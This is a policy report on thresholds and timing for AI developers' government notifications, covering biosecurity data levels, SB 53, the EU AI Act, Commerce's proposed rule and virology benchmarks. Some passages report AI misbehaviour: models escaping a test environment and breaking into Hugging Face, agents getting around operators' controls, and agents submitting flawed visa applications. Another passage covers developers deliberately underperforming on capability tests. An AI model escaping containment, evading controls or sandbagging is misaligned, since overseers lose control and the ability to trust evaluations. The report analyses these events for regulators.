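*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The higher levels cover data that link viruses to traits such as transmissibility, and Level 4 is for variants that come from potentially pandemic families and are more dangerous than the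 natural strains. The paper proposes using the levels to control access to newly created data, but they could also be used to decide which developers have to notify.

The evidence for the idea comes from models whose developers excluded some biological data from training. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks when trained without viral proteins, and Evo 2 did poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses, it became better at predicting viral sequences outside its training data.

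That experiment is also the best argument for a trigger based on training data. Fine-tuning takes little compute, and about one in five models in Epoch AI's database are fine-tuned versions of an existing model. Someone who downloads an open protein model and trains it further on pathogen data could stay far below the 10^23 threshold while adding the ability that worries regulators. A data trigger would, in principle, cover that person, and developers would know before training began whether it applied to them.

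A duty triggered by any viral training data would cover many harmless projects, because about 2% of the protein sequences in UniProtKB, one of the most widely used databases, are viral. A narrower rule might be manageable. Of the 1,009 models for which Epoch AI has dataset information, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Many of those projects probably support surveillance or vaccine design, and their developers would reasonably object to being treated as suspects, but a short notification would burden them much less than losing access to the data.

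Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability. Some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If models learn to generalize from ordinary data, the scheme would need revision. The scheme also would not cover RFdiffusion, which was trained on ordinary protein structures.

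### Using tested ability as the trigger

Rivera would replace compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do. Commerce could require developers of models with potential capabilities of concern to report and submit to testing before release. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* favored a similar approach, in which a measurable indicator triggers an agreed response.

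This would target the risk directly, but Rivera concedes that few tests exist for biological tools and that their varied inputs and outputs make a common test hard to design. Existing measures mostly compare a model's predictions with laboratory results, which provides little evidence about whether a non-expert could misuse it. The 2026 review adds that a model can pass some sequence benchmarks by picking up simple features such as sequence length, and lists the lack of standard capability thresholds as a current gap. Developers are not filling this gap on their own. Epoch AI found reported risk-related evaluations for 2.3% of the models in its database, and most of those were frontier language models.

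Tests also come too late for the first notification. It would be sensible for the developer to declare sensitive data and planned compute before training, and for test results to determine afterward whether the model needs closer attention. The declaration requirement would still miss RFdiffusion, so a regulator would also have to watch for newly released tools, as RAND now plans to do with a public observatory.

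## Other ways to decide who must report

Lawmakers could instead base reporting duties on what a model can do, how much money its developer has, how many people use the model, or what they use it for. Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on such questions after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sorts thresholds into four types by what they measure: the developer, for example its number of employees; the resources used to build the model, including training compute; the model's test results; and its impact once people use it.

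Their default advice is to choose the threshold that matches the law's purpose. For public health, this suggests that a duty meant to prevent a deliberate outbreak should depend on tests of the model's biological ability, while a duty meant to catch bad medical advice should depend on how many people rely on the model, and for what.

This advice is hard to follow. Bommasani and colleagues also ask when a developer can know whether it is over a threshold, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. They cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule can fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. Training compute does fairly well on all these points, which helps explain why lawmakers keep using it. By contrast, test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release.

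### Tested capability

The EU already formally uses a capability trigger, since exceeding its 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Article 51 of the EU AI Act calls for evaluating those capabilities with suitable tools and benchmarks, but it does not name any.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests classifying models by their benchmark scores. The developer runs its model on public benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, then combines the scores into one number. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few dimensions along which models differ most. If the result reaches that of a chosen reference model, the new model counts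 as having high-impact capabilities. A worked example with four benchmarks and more than 30 models uses GPT-4o as the reference, but the authority would make the real choice. The developer of a model that does poorly on a single benchmark could skip the rest, which would spare most small developers the expense.

A distilled model that was cheap to train could cross this threshold, since the method ignores how the model acquired its abilities. But the benchmarks measure general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves warn that coding tests would be no use for judging biological ability, and a high mathematics score is weak evidence that a model could guide a novice through culturing a virus. Most of these tests could not be run on Evo 2. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose, so the study proposes countermeasures and updating the whole procedure every six months.

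Direct tests of dangerous abilities come too late to trigger a first notification, as they do for biological models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, when some risks may first appear. They add that a duty triggered by finding dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for them.

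One way around the timing problem is to combine triggers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes reports at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. She designed this for staff reporting to the leaders of a hypothetical government-run AI project, but the growth trigger has precedents in industry. By her account, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. She would also set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so that officials have time to act.

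### Revenue and research spending

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) uses both training compute and revenue to decide what a company must report. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a foundation model that will use more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

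A company usually knows both figures before training begins, and accountants can check the revenue. But revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing yet would escape the fuller duties, however capable its model. Legislators accepted this gap to protect smaller companies. They acknowledged in the statute that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly.

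SB 53 might also cover companies that nobody had in mind. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether the law counts the compute from the original training run when a company fine-tunes another developer's model. If it does, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's open Qwen models for customer service, and might not know it, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. If it does not, companies such as Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, could adapt near-frontier models with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. He also thinks California may need to add the larger model's compute to that of a model distilled from it.

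New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and set a $100 million minimum for compute costs, but the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the duty to report on a developer's spending, not on its models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the amount is only illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

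A spending trigger covers everything a company does, including its small models. OpenAI's o1-mini was better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models, a powerful agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Together the models could pose a risk that neither poses alone, which a rule that assesses each model separately would miss.

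Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare the companies with banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole institution. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so drug regulators can approve products one by one. Companies also change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to update a threshold based on company spending less often than one based on a model's characteristics.

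The authors consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company could stay below the threshold by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. They respond that bank regulators and courts already handle similar tricks by asking who controls whom, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. The second objection, that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier, is harder for them to answer. They think the largest developers would still need rules of their own, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

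That is a serious weakness in a rule meant to protect public health, since some of the most worrying biological tools are small and cheap. The sample statute also covers only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A drug company could spend $1 billion on protein-design models without having to report anything.

Three weeks earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic company-size thresholds. DeepSeek had shown that a small developer can build an influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may themselves look small by measures such as head count. A size threshold could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would exclude most of those companies but could still miss a developer like DeepSeek.

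### Number of users

The European Commission must weigh the seven criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* when it considers designating a model that is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Most concern the model itself: its parameters, training data, training compute, input and output types, and benchmark results. The annex includes biological sequences among its examples of inputs and outputs, but a model must first count as general-purpose. The remaining criteria concern the model's reach, so a model of ordinary ability can qualify because of its impact. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and also considers the number of registered end-users.

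Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They propose that providers above certain thresholds report monthly user counts to the authority. They worry that a model's biases and errors, trivial in one conversation, add up across millions. They expect these harms to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but say the harms are "almost certainly" happening already. Their examples are political, social and cultural bias and misinformation about subjects such as climate change, but false reassurance about a drug interaction would spread in the same way.

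User numbers are a better guide to everyday health harms than training compute, but they are only known after release, too late to trigger any notification before it. They are also hard to obtain for open models, which people can download and run without telling the developer. A threshold based on user numbers would cover a popular app that only corrects spelling but miss a specialist tool with a few hundred dangerous users.

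The EU criteria also fit poorly when one company builds the model and another runs the product. If a medical chatbot with 50 million users runs on another company's model, the model's provider may see only one business customer. Röttger and colleagues consider this kind of access as well as access through a provider's own app, but their study excludes the risks of using a model in critical settings such as health care.

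### Use in health care

A law could instead require a report from anyone who offers an AI system for a medical purpose. This rule is simple enough to apply to a program that predicts sepsis. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that a developer of predictive AI starts with an intended task and chooses training data to match it. The developer of a general model has no single task in mind, and learns how many people ask the model about their medicines only by examining their conversations.

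Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how broad a use-based rule can become. The bill would have required impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. Because it also covered minor decisions that led to a larger one, a small business might have had to assess its use of social media to advertise a vacancy. A clinic that used a chatbot to sort appointment requests could plausibly have needed an assessment too.

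Their other main objection is that users cannot detect or correct dangerous properties that a model acquired in training. This is convincing for a model that deceives people, but less so for a medical chatbot. The company that offers the chatbot chose its purpose, wrote its instructions and can read the complaints, so it is well placed to notice that the chatbot recommends wrong doses. The bigger problem is that the rule would not cover general chatbots that nobody markets as medical, even though people ask them medical questions.

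In another study for the Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend a compromise that reserves the most costly safety tests for models that are above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk domains. A model intended for diagnosing patients would presumably qualify.

### The triggers applied to four developers

The table applies these triggers to four imaginary developers. The leading general developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earns billions of dollars a year and serves hundreds of millions of people. A non-profit institute has trained a biological model with 10^24 operations, about half of Evo 2's estimated compute. A small company has cheaply trained a model to imitate a leading one. The medical chatbot company has 50 million users but runs its product on another firm's model and has trained none of its own.

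| Trigger | When the answer is known | Leading general developer | Non-profit biological model | Cheap distilled model | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | before training | yes | no | no | no |
| SB 53's fuller duties: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | usually before training | yes | no | no | no |
| General benchmark scores | after training | yes | no | yes, if it matches the reference model | no, though the underlying model may qualify |
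| Tests of dangerous biological ability | after training | probably | possibly, but few tests exist | possibly | no, though the underlying model may qualify |
| $1 billion in AI research spending | when the company sets its budget | yes | no | no | no |
| Number of users | after release | yes | unlikely | only if it becomes popular | yes if the rule covers products; the EU's covers models |
| Use in health care | at product design, or from user records | only if general chatbots count | no | only if sold for health care | yes |

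Every trigger that can be checked before training covers the leading developer and misses the other three, except that Biden's separate 10^23 threshold would have covered the biological model, assuming that the duty extended to non-profits. It is hard to cover the distilled model without testing it, or the chatbot company without a rule about products. Early notice from the largest developers and reports from medical chatbot companies therefore probably need separate rules. A single threshold low enough to cover all four would also cover thousands of harmless projects.

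### Who can change a threshold

Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce change the technical conditions for reporting after consulting other departments, without going to Congress. Although this should have been the quickest procedure, the department took more than ten months to propose its first rule. A new president can also abolish a threshold set this way on his first day, as Trump did by revoking the order before the rule was final.

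A delegated act changing the EU's 10^25 threshold takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The preamble to the EU AI Act anticipates such changes and says benchmarks should supplement the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. The Commission is therefore more likely to raise the threshold soon than to adopt new tests of capability or reach.

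California's procedure is slower. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The statute calls for simple definitions that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify, much as Bommasani and colleagues recommended. The department must also align them with any federal definition that serves the same purposes. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists June 1, 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

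The department can only recommend changes, however. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts of the bill let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power along with other provisions that opponents disliked. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. New York and Illinois would then have to amend their own laws to keep the three states' definitions the same.

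### What industry, safety groups and researchers want

Few people in the debate defend 10^26 as a permanent threshold. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, approves of SB 53's limited scope but criticizes its definition of a frontier model.

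AI companies have concentrated on getting a federal law. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its proposal on June 2, 2026, the same week as a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act. Anthropic and Google have published proposals too. The House draft keeps California's definition, so if Congress passed it unchanged, the threshold that Biden's officials chose in 2023 would become federal law.

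Researchers have mostly argued for keeping thresholds and updating them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the California experts' draft, acknowledges that numerical thresholds go out of date but notes that governments set them anyway in other fields. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the EU's 10^25 threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

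Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a safety advocacy group, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria." A company cannot predict whether the government will step in under such a system, as it could under even a crude compute threshold.

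## Telling the government while a model is being trained

Lawmakers must decide when companies report, as well as which companies must. The White House order of 2023 covered planned training, so a company could have to report before training began. The Commerce Department implemented this with a survey and then proposed quarterly notices. Trump's revocation of the order left the EU's AI Act as the main law requiring developers to notify a government about a large model before they finish it.

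### The power Commerce used

The Defense Production Act lets the president require reports from companies, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony, to the extent he considers necessary to administer the Act. He can also use this power to study whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the notice in the Federal Register.

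BIS normally uses this power to survey industries that matter to the military, at the request of bodies such as the Department of Defense and NASA. Most of these surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances and production. The survey it sent to AI companies on January 26, 2024, had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, including training plans, security and red-team results.

Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public." The companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two of them could have answered the same question about biological weapons with results that nobody could compare.

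The public does not know what the companies reported, because the Act prohibits the government from publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. Commerce later estimated that zero to 15 companies were covered, which is the closest thing to a published result. That range is surprisingly vague given that the department had just questioned the companies, though confidentiality may explain it.

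### The proposed quarterly notices

Under the rule BIS proposed in September 2024, a company would email the bureau on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice would list any training run above 10^26 operations that the company was conducting or planned to begin in the next six months.

Suppose that the rule had taken effect, and that a company set aside chips on September 20 for a covered run starting on March 1:

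- The July 15 notice covers plans up to January 15, so it would not have included the run even if the company had already decided on it.
- The October 15 notice covers plans up to April 15. The run belongs here, 137 days before training starts.
- The January 15 notice covers plans up to July 15, so the company would list the run again.

BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them, and another 14 each time they were still incomplete. The company would have seven days to clarify an answer and could ask for more time. BIS set no deadline for sending its questions. If it sent them on November 3, the answers would be due by December 3, about three months before training began. If it did not send them until spring, training would already be under way.

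A company that planned well ahead would give between three and six months' notice, depending on where its start date fell in the reporting cycle. A company that decided in late January to begin on February 1 would first report the run on April 15, when a 90-day run would be about four-fifths done. Such late decisions would probably be rare, because a company has to secure tens of thousands of chips before it can start.

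The questions had to cover the company's training activities and the protections around them, who held the model's weights (its parameters), red-team results, and any other information relevant to safety, reliability or national security. BIS could also ask about other topics, such as whether a company planned to train on virology data, but the rule did not require it to.

Companies would also have kept reporting after their runs ended. If the March run finished in late May and the company planned no others, it would report the run for the last time on July 15. In each of the next seven quarters, it would email BIS to confirm that it had nothing to report, ending on April 15 two years after the run. BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies new to it. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

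Owners of large computing clusters also had to report to BIS, which gave it a rough way to notice when a developer had failed to report a training run. The threshold for a cluster was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so BIS would have known who owned clusters capable of a covered run even if no one reported the run.

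Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer using their servers to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. This part of the order drew on emergency economic powers and concerns about hacking, so it would have covered a model dangerous to public health only by coincidence.

Commerce accepted comments on the quarterly notices until October 11, 2024, and had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the rule but left in place the Defense Production Act and the older delegation to Commerce, both of which BIS had cited as authority. On BIS's reading of the law, a later president could order a similar survey without new legislation.

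### The objection to using a defense statute

Congress wrote the Act so that industry could supply the national defense, and one can object that Commerce was going beyond that purpose by using it to supervise the safety of consumer software. BIS planned to collect the quarterly reports under an existing clearance for assessments of the "US Industrial Base." But those assessments study an industry at one point in time, while the AI rule would have required companies to report on their models' behavior for as long as they kept training large ones. Buchanan's remark supports the objection, since checking that a product is safe before the public gets it is a consumer regulator's job.

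Commerce replied by connecting each of its questions to defense. Manufacturers already build AI into aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment, and the department argued that American suppliers would have to adopt dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know who was building these models and whether more support was necessary. It needed safety results because an unreliable model inside military equipment could kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. Commerce also wanted to prepare for adversaries and non-state actors who might use the models to develop weapons, and it gave this as its reason for requesting red-team results on biological weapons.

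The Defense Production Act is a good enough basis for requiring developers to report on models that could help cause deliberate outbreaks. Its definition of national defense includes homeland security, and whether a chatbot could help a terrorist culture anthrax is a homeland security question by any ordinary reading. The Act is a much weaker basis for requiring reports on everyday harm. A chatbot that tells civilians to take the wrong dose has little to do with the defense industry, even though Executive Order 14110 mentions public health in its definition of a covered model. Because Commerce never finished its reporting rule, no court had to decide how far the Act's authority extends.

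The choice of statute also had a practical drawback. Secrecy makes sense for details of how a company guards its weights, but it would also have kept test results from outside researchers and probably from state health departments.

### The European two-week notice

The EU requires notification when specific events occur rather than on a fixed schedule. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a page that reproduces that part of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that the model will. Since the presumption that a model has these capabilities is based on training compute, most providers can tell from their computing plans whether it will apply.

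The duty can begin so early because, according to the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and providers allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. If a company set aside its chips on September 20 for the run in March, and knew then how large the run would be, it would owe notice by October 4, and the EU would hear 11 days before BIS.

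The weak point is the word "known." A company could plan a run slightly below the threshold and then extend it depending on the results, in which case the two weeks would start only when it decided to continue. Because the Commission allows a 30% margin for compute estimates, a provider close to the threshold might also conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report. Neither problem matters much for the largest runs, which now use well over ten times as much compute as the European threshold.

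The Commission's AI Office has a dedicated email address for notifications and offers practical guidance to providers that need to make one, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The number of notices it has received does not appear to be public. The office's first known use of its enforcement powers concerned matters other than notification. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on August 29, 2026 the office sent formal requests for information about model safety and security, without naming the recipients, and asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data.

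An incident that summer suggests how little a notification covers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes how OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Even a punctual notice would only have told the Commission that the models existed, and someone would still have had to report the break-in.

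### Notice before release under other laws

California's SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state that it has started a covered training run. The company must publish basic facts about a new model by the day of release. Officials may learn something sooner from large developers, which must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could include a model that staff had used for six months before its release.

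The disclosure statements due in New York and Illinois do not cover training runs either. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to send the results to the science ministry. It does not require a separate notice when a training run starts.

The voluntary American framework concerns finished models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that developers give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The White House says it will keep the framework secret.

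The table applies these arrangements to the run that starts on March 1, supposing that the company releases the model on September 1.

| Arrangement | When officials would first hear | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | October 4, five months before training | in force |
| Commerce's proposed rule | October 15, four and a half months before training | never made final |
| US voluntary framework | August 2 at the earliest, two months after training | voluntary |
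| California's SB 53 | September 1 at the latest, possibly sooner through risk summaries | in force |

### Companies' promises to alert governments

Some developers have said they will tell a government when a model becomes dangerous, even if the law does not require it. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared developers' promises and found two such promises.

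Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at higher levels. It promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the second level's. Google DeepMind's promise had more conditions. It would "aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels, the model posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety," and sharing would help safety.

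These promises could lead to opposite results for the same model. A model might give a novice real help with culturing a virus, while its developer is confident that its filters block such requests. Anthropic would still have to notify the government if the model needed the stricter protections, whereas Google DeepMind could decide that it had mitigated the risk and had nothing to share. Biden's order was closer to Anthropic's approach, since safeguards did not exempt a model.

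The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Meta had agreed with Anthropic and Google to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but this sharing is among the companies, through the Frontier Model Forum, and the details of how it works are unclear. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had set up contacts with government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for certain risks, such as biological ones.

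Companies can rewrite promises like these whenever they want. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this the central instability of self-regulation. The proposal would require every large developer to state in its published safety framework when it will notify federal authorities. A regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could change those standards only to make them more protective.

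So far the Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a late September accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which falls well short of a promise to tell officials about a training run. In October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they address cases in which AI agents get around their operators' controls without being instructed to, and that notifying the government is one of the recommended steps.

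A task force that Trump set up on October 4 is considering mandatory incident reports from developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton's example was a set of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. Under a rule written around such cases, officials would learn of some events before a model's release, but only after something had gone wrong.

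### Reporting how companies use AI to build AI

Requiring notice of a training run is based on the assumption that a model's abilities change during that run. That assumption weakens as developers hand more of their research to AI agents, which can improve a company's models continually between large runs. In late October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation to let the federal government see more of this work. The group had already described such a scheme in some detail in its August blueprint.

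The blueprint borrows from the reports that listed companies file with American securities regulators. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The duty would apply to companies that had started a training run of at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

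The main figures would be ones that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the proportion of the agents' outputs that a person had examined. Companies could supplement these with their own estimates, such as the hours of human research the agents had replaced. They would also have to describe whether supervisors could intervene before an agent's work was used, and whether the agents produced more work than anyone could properly assess. The law would punish knowingly false statements, but no company would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure.

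ARI argues that automated research deserves its own filings because it could speed up progress in every other area of risk, including biological weapons, so much that safety standards would be out of date before regulators finished writing them. Companies hold the evidence on whether this is happening and have reasons to keep it private. Both points are reasonable, but the share of computing power that agents use doesn't show what they are working on. A company could automate most of its programming without making its models any better at virology. For public health, the filings would work best as a warning that last quarter's biological test results might no longer hold.

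### What officials can do with early notice

Some precautions are possible only before training, such as leaving certain viral genomes out of the data, as Evo 2's developers did. An official who hears about a biological model before training can ask its developer to consider doing the same. After training, the developer would have to retrain the model, try to remove the knowledge or rely on safeguards.

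Early notice also gives officials time to ask about security. In the example, the finished weights sit on the company's servers for three months before release, and a thief who took them in June would have a powerful model that the public did not know about. BIS's questions about physical and cyber protections would have reached the company before there were finished weights to steal. The EU notice, by contrast, concerns whether the model meets the threshold, so the Commission would have to ask about security separately.

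A company may also use a model internally for a long time, or never release it. ARI points to evidence that models have reached dangerous levels of ability in internal use before the public could try them. If developers had to notify the government only at release, it might never learn of such a model.

Early notice is much less useful for judging what a model will be able to do. Developers can test partly trained copies, but a copy that has not been fine-tuned often follows instructions badly, so a poor score on a virology test may be weak evidence about the finished model. Officials would know even less about the everyday medical advice it will give, which depends on the fine-tuning, the instructions a chatbot company later adds and who uses the chatbot.

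Test results would therefore have to come in a later report, and Commerce's schedule left little time for one. The July 15 notice would be the first after the example run ended. If BIS sent questions about red-team results on July 29, the company would have until August 28 to answer, four days before it released the model.

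## What health-related safety tests measure

A company answering Commerce's questions about red-team results would have sent mostly scores, ratings and percentages, few of which mean much by themselves. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology, a result that is hard to judge without knowing that expert virologists average 0.22. To interpret a result, an official needs to know what the task was, who or what the developer compared the model with, and whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards.

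Developers run biological tests mainly to decide whether a model has crossed one of their own thresholds for stronger precautions. Anthropic describes two such thresholds in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the report on the model's tests that accompanies its release. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

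OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. In 2025, it defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google uses "critical capability levels," at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

### Knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so a developer can run it on every new model at little expense. The best-known benchmark for biological misuse is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover practical laboratory problems and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer language model, the VCT has 279 questions, and 172 of them need images.

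To answer a question correctly, a model must pick out all the true statements from a list of four to ten, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would be right about once in 32 tries. The experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, averaged 22.1%. The best model tested in 2025 outscored 94% of them, even on questions within their own specialties.

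Correct answers on a health-related safety test are good evidence that a model holds practical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about misuse, since a person with the right answer still has to put it into practice.

Scores from different virology tests are also hard to compare. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers another set of 350 virology questions from the same nonprofit, SecureBio. The human average on this set is 40%, so a score of 45% would be only slightly above average, while on the earlier test it would be double the human average.

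A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates good models from better ones. This usually happens as scores approach 100%, but the VCT is losing its ability to separate the leading models well before that. Anthropic recently updated how it runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 under the new one. Their order reversed although neither model had changed, so a gap of three or four points is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. Anthropic considers a result notable when it reaches the expert average. All of these scores are about two and a half times that average, so passing it no longer distinguishes a new model from last year's.

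Anthropic also runs harder automated tests. On two longer tasks that require a model to plan how to obtain a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable capability. Another test checks whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because its automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not.

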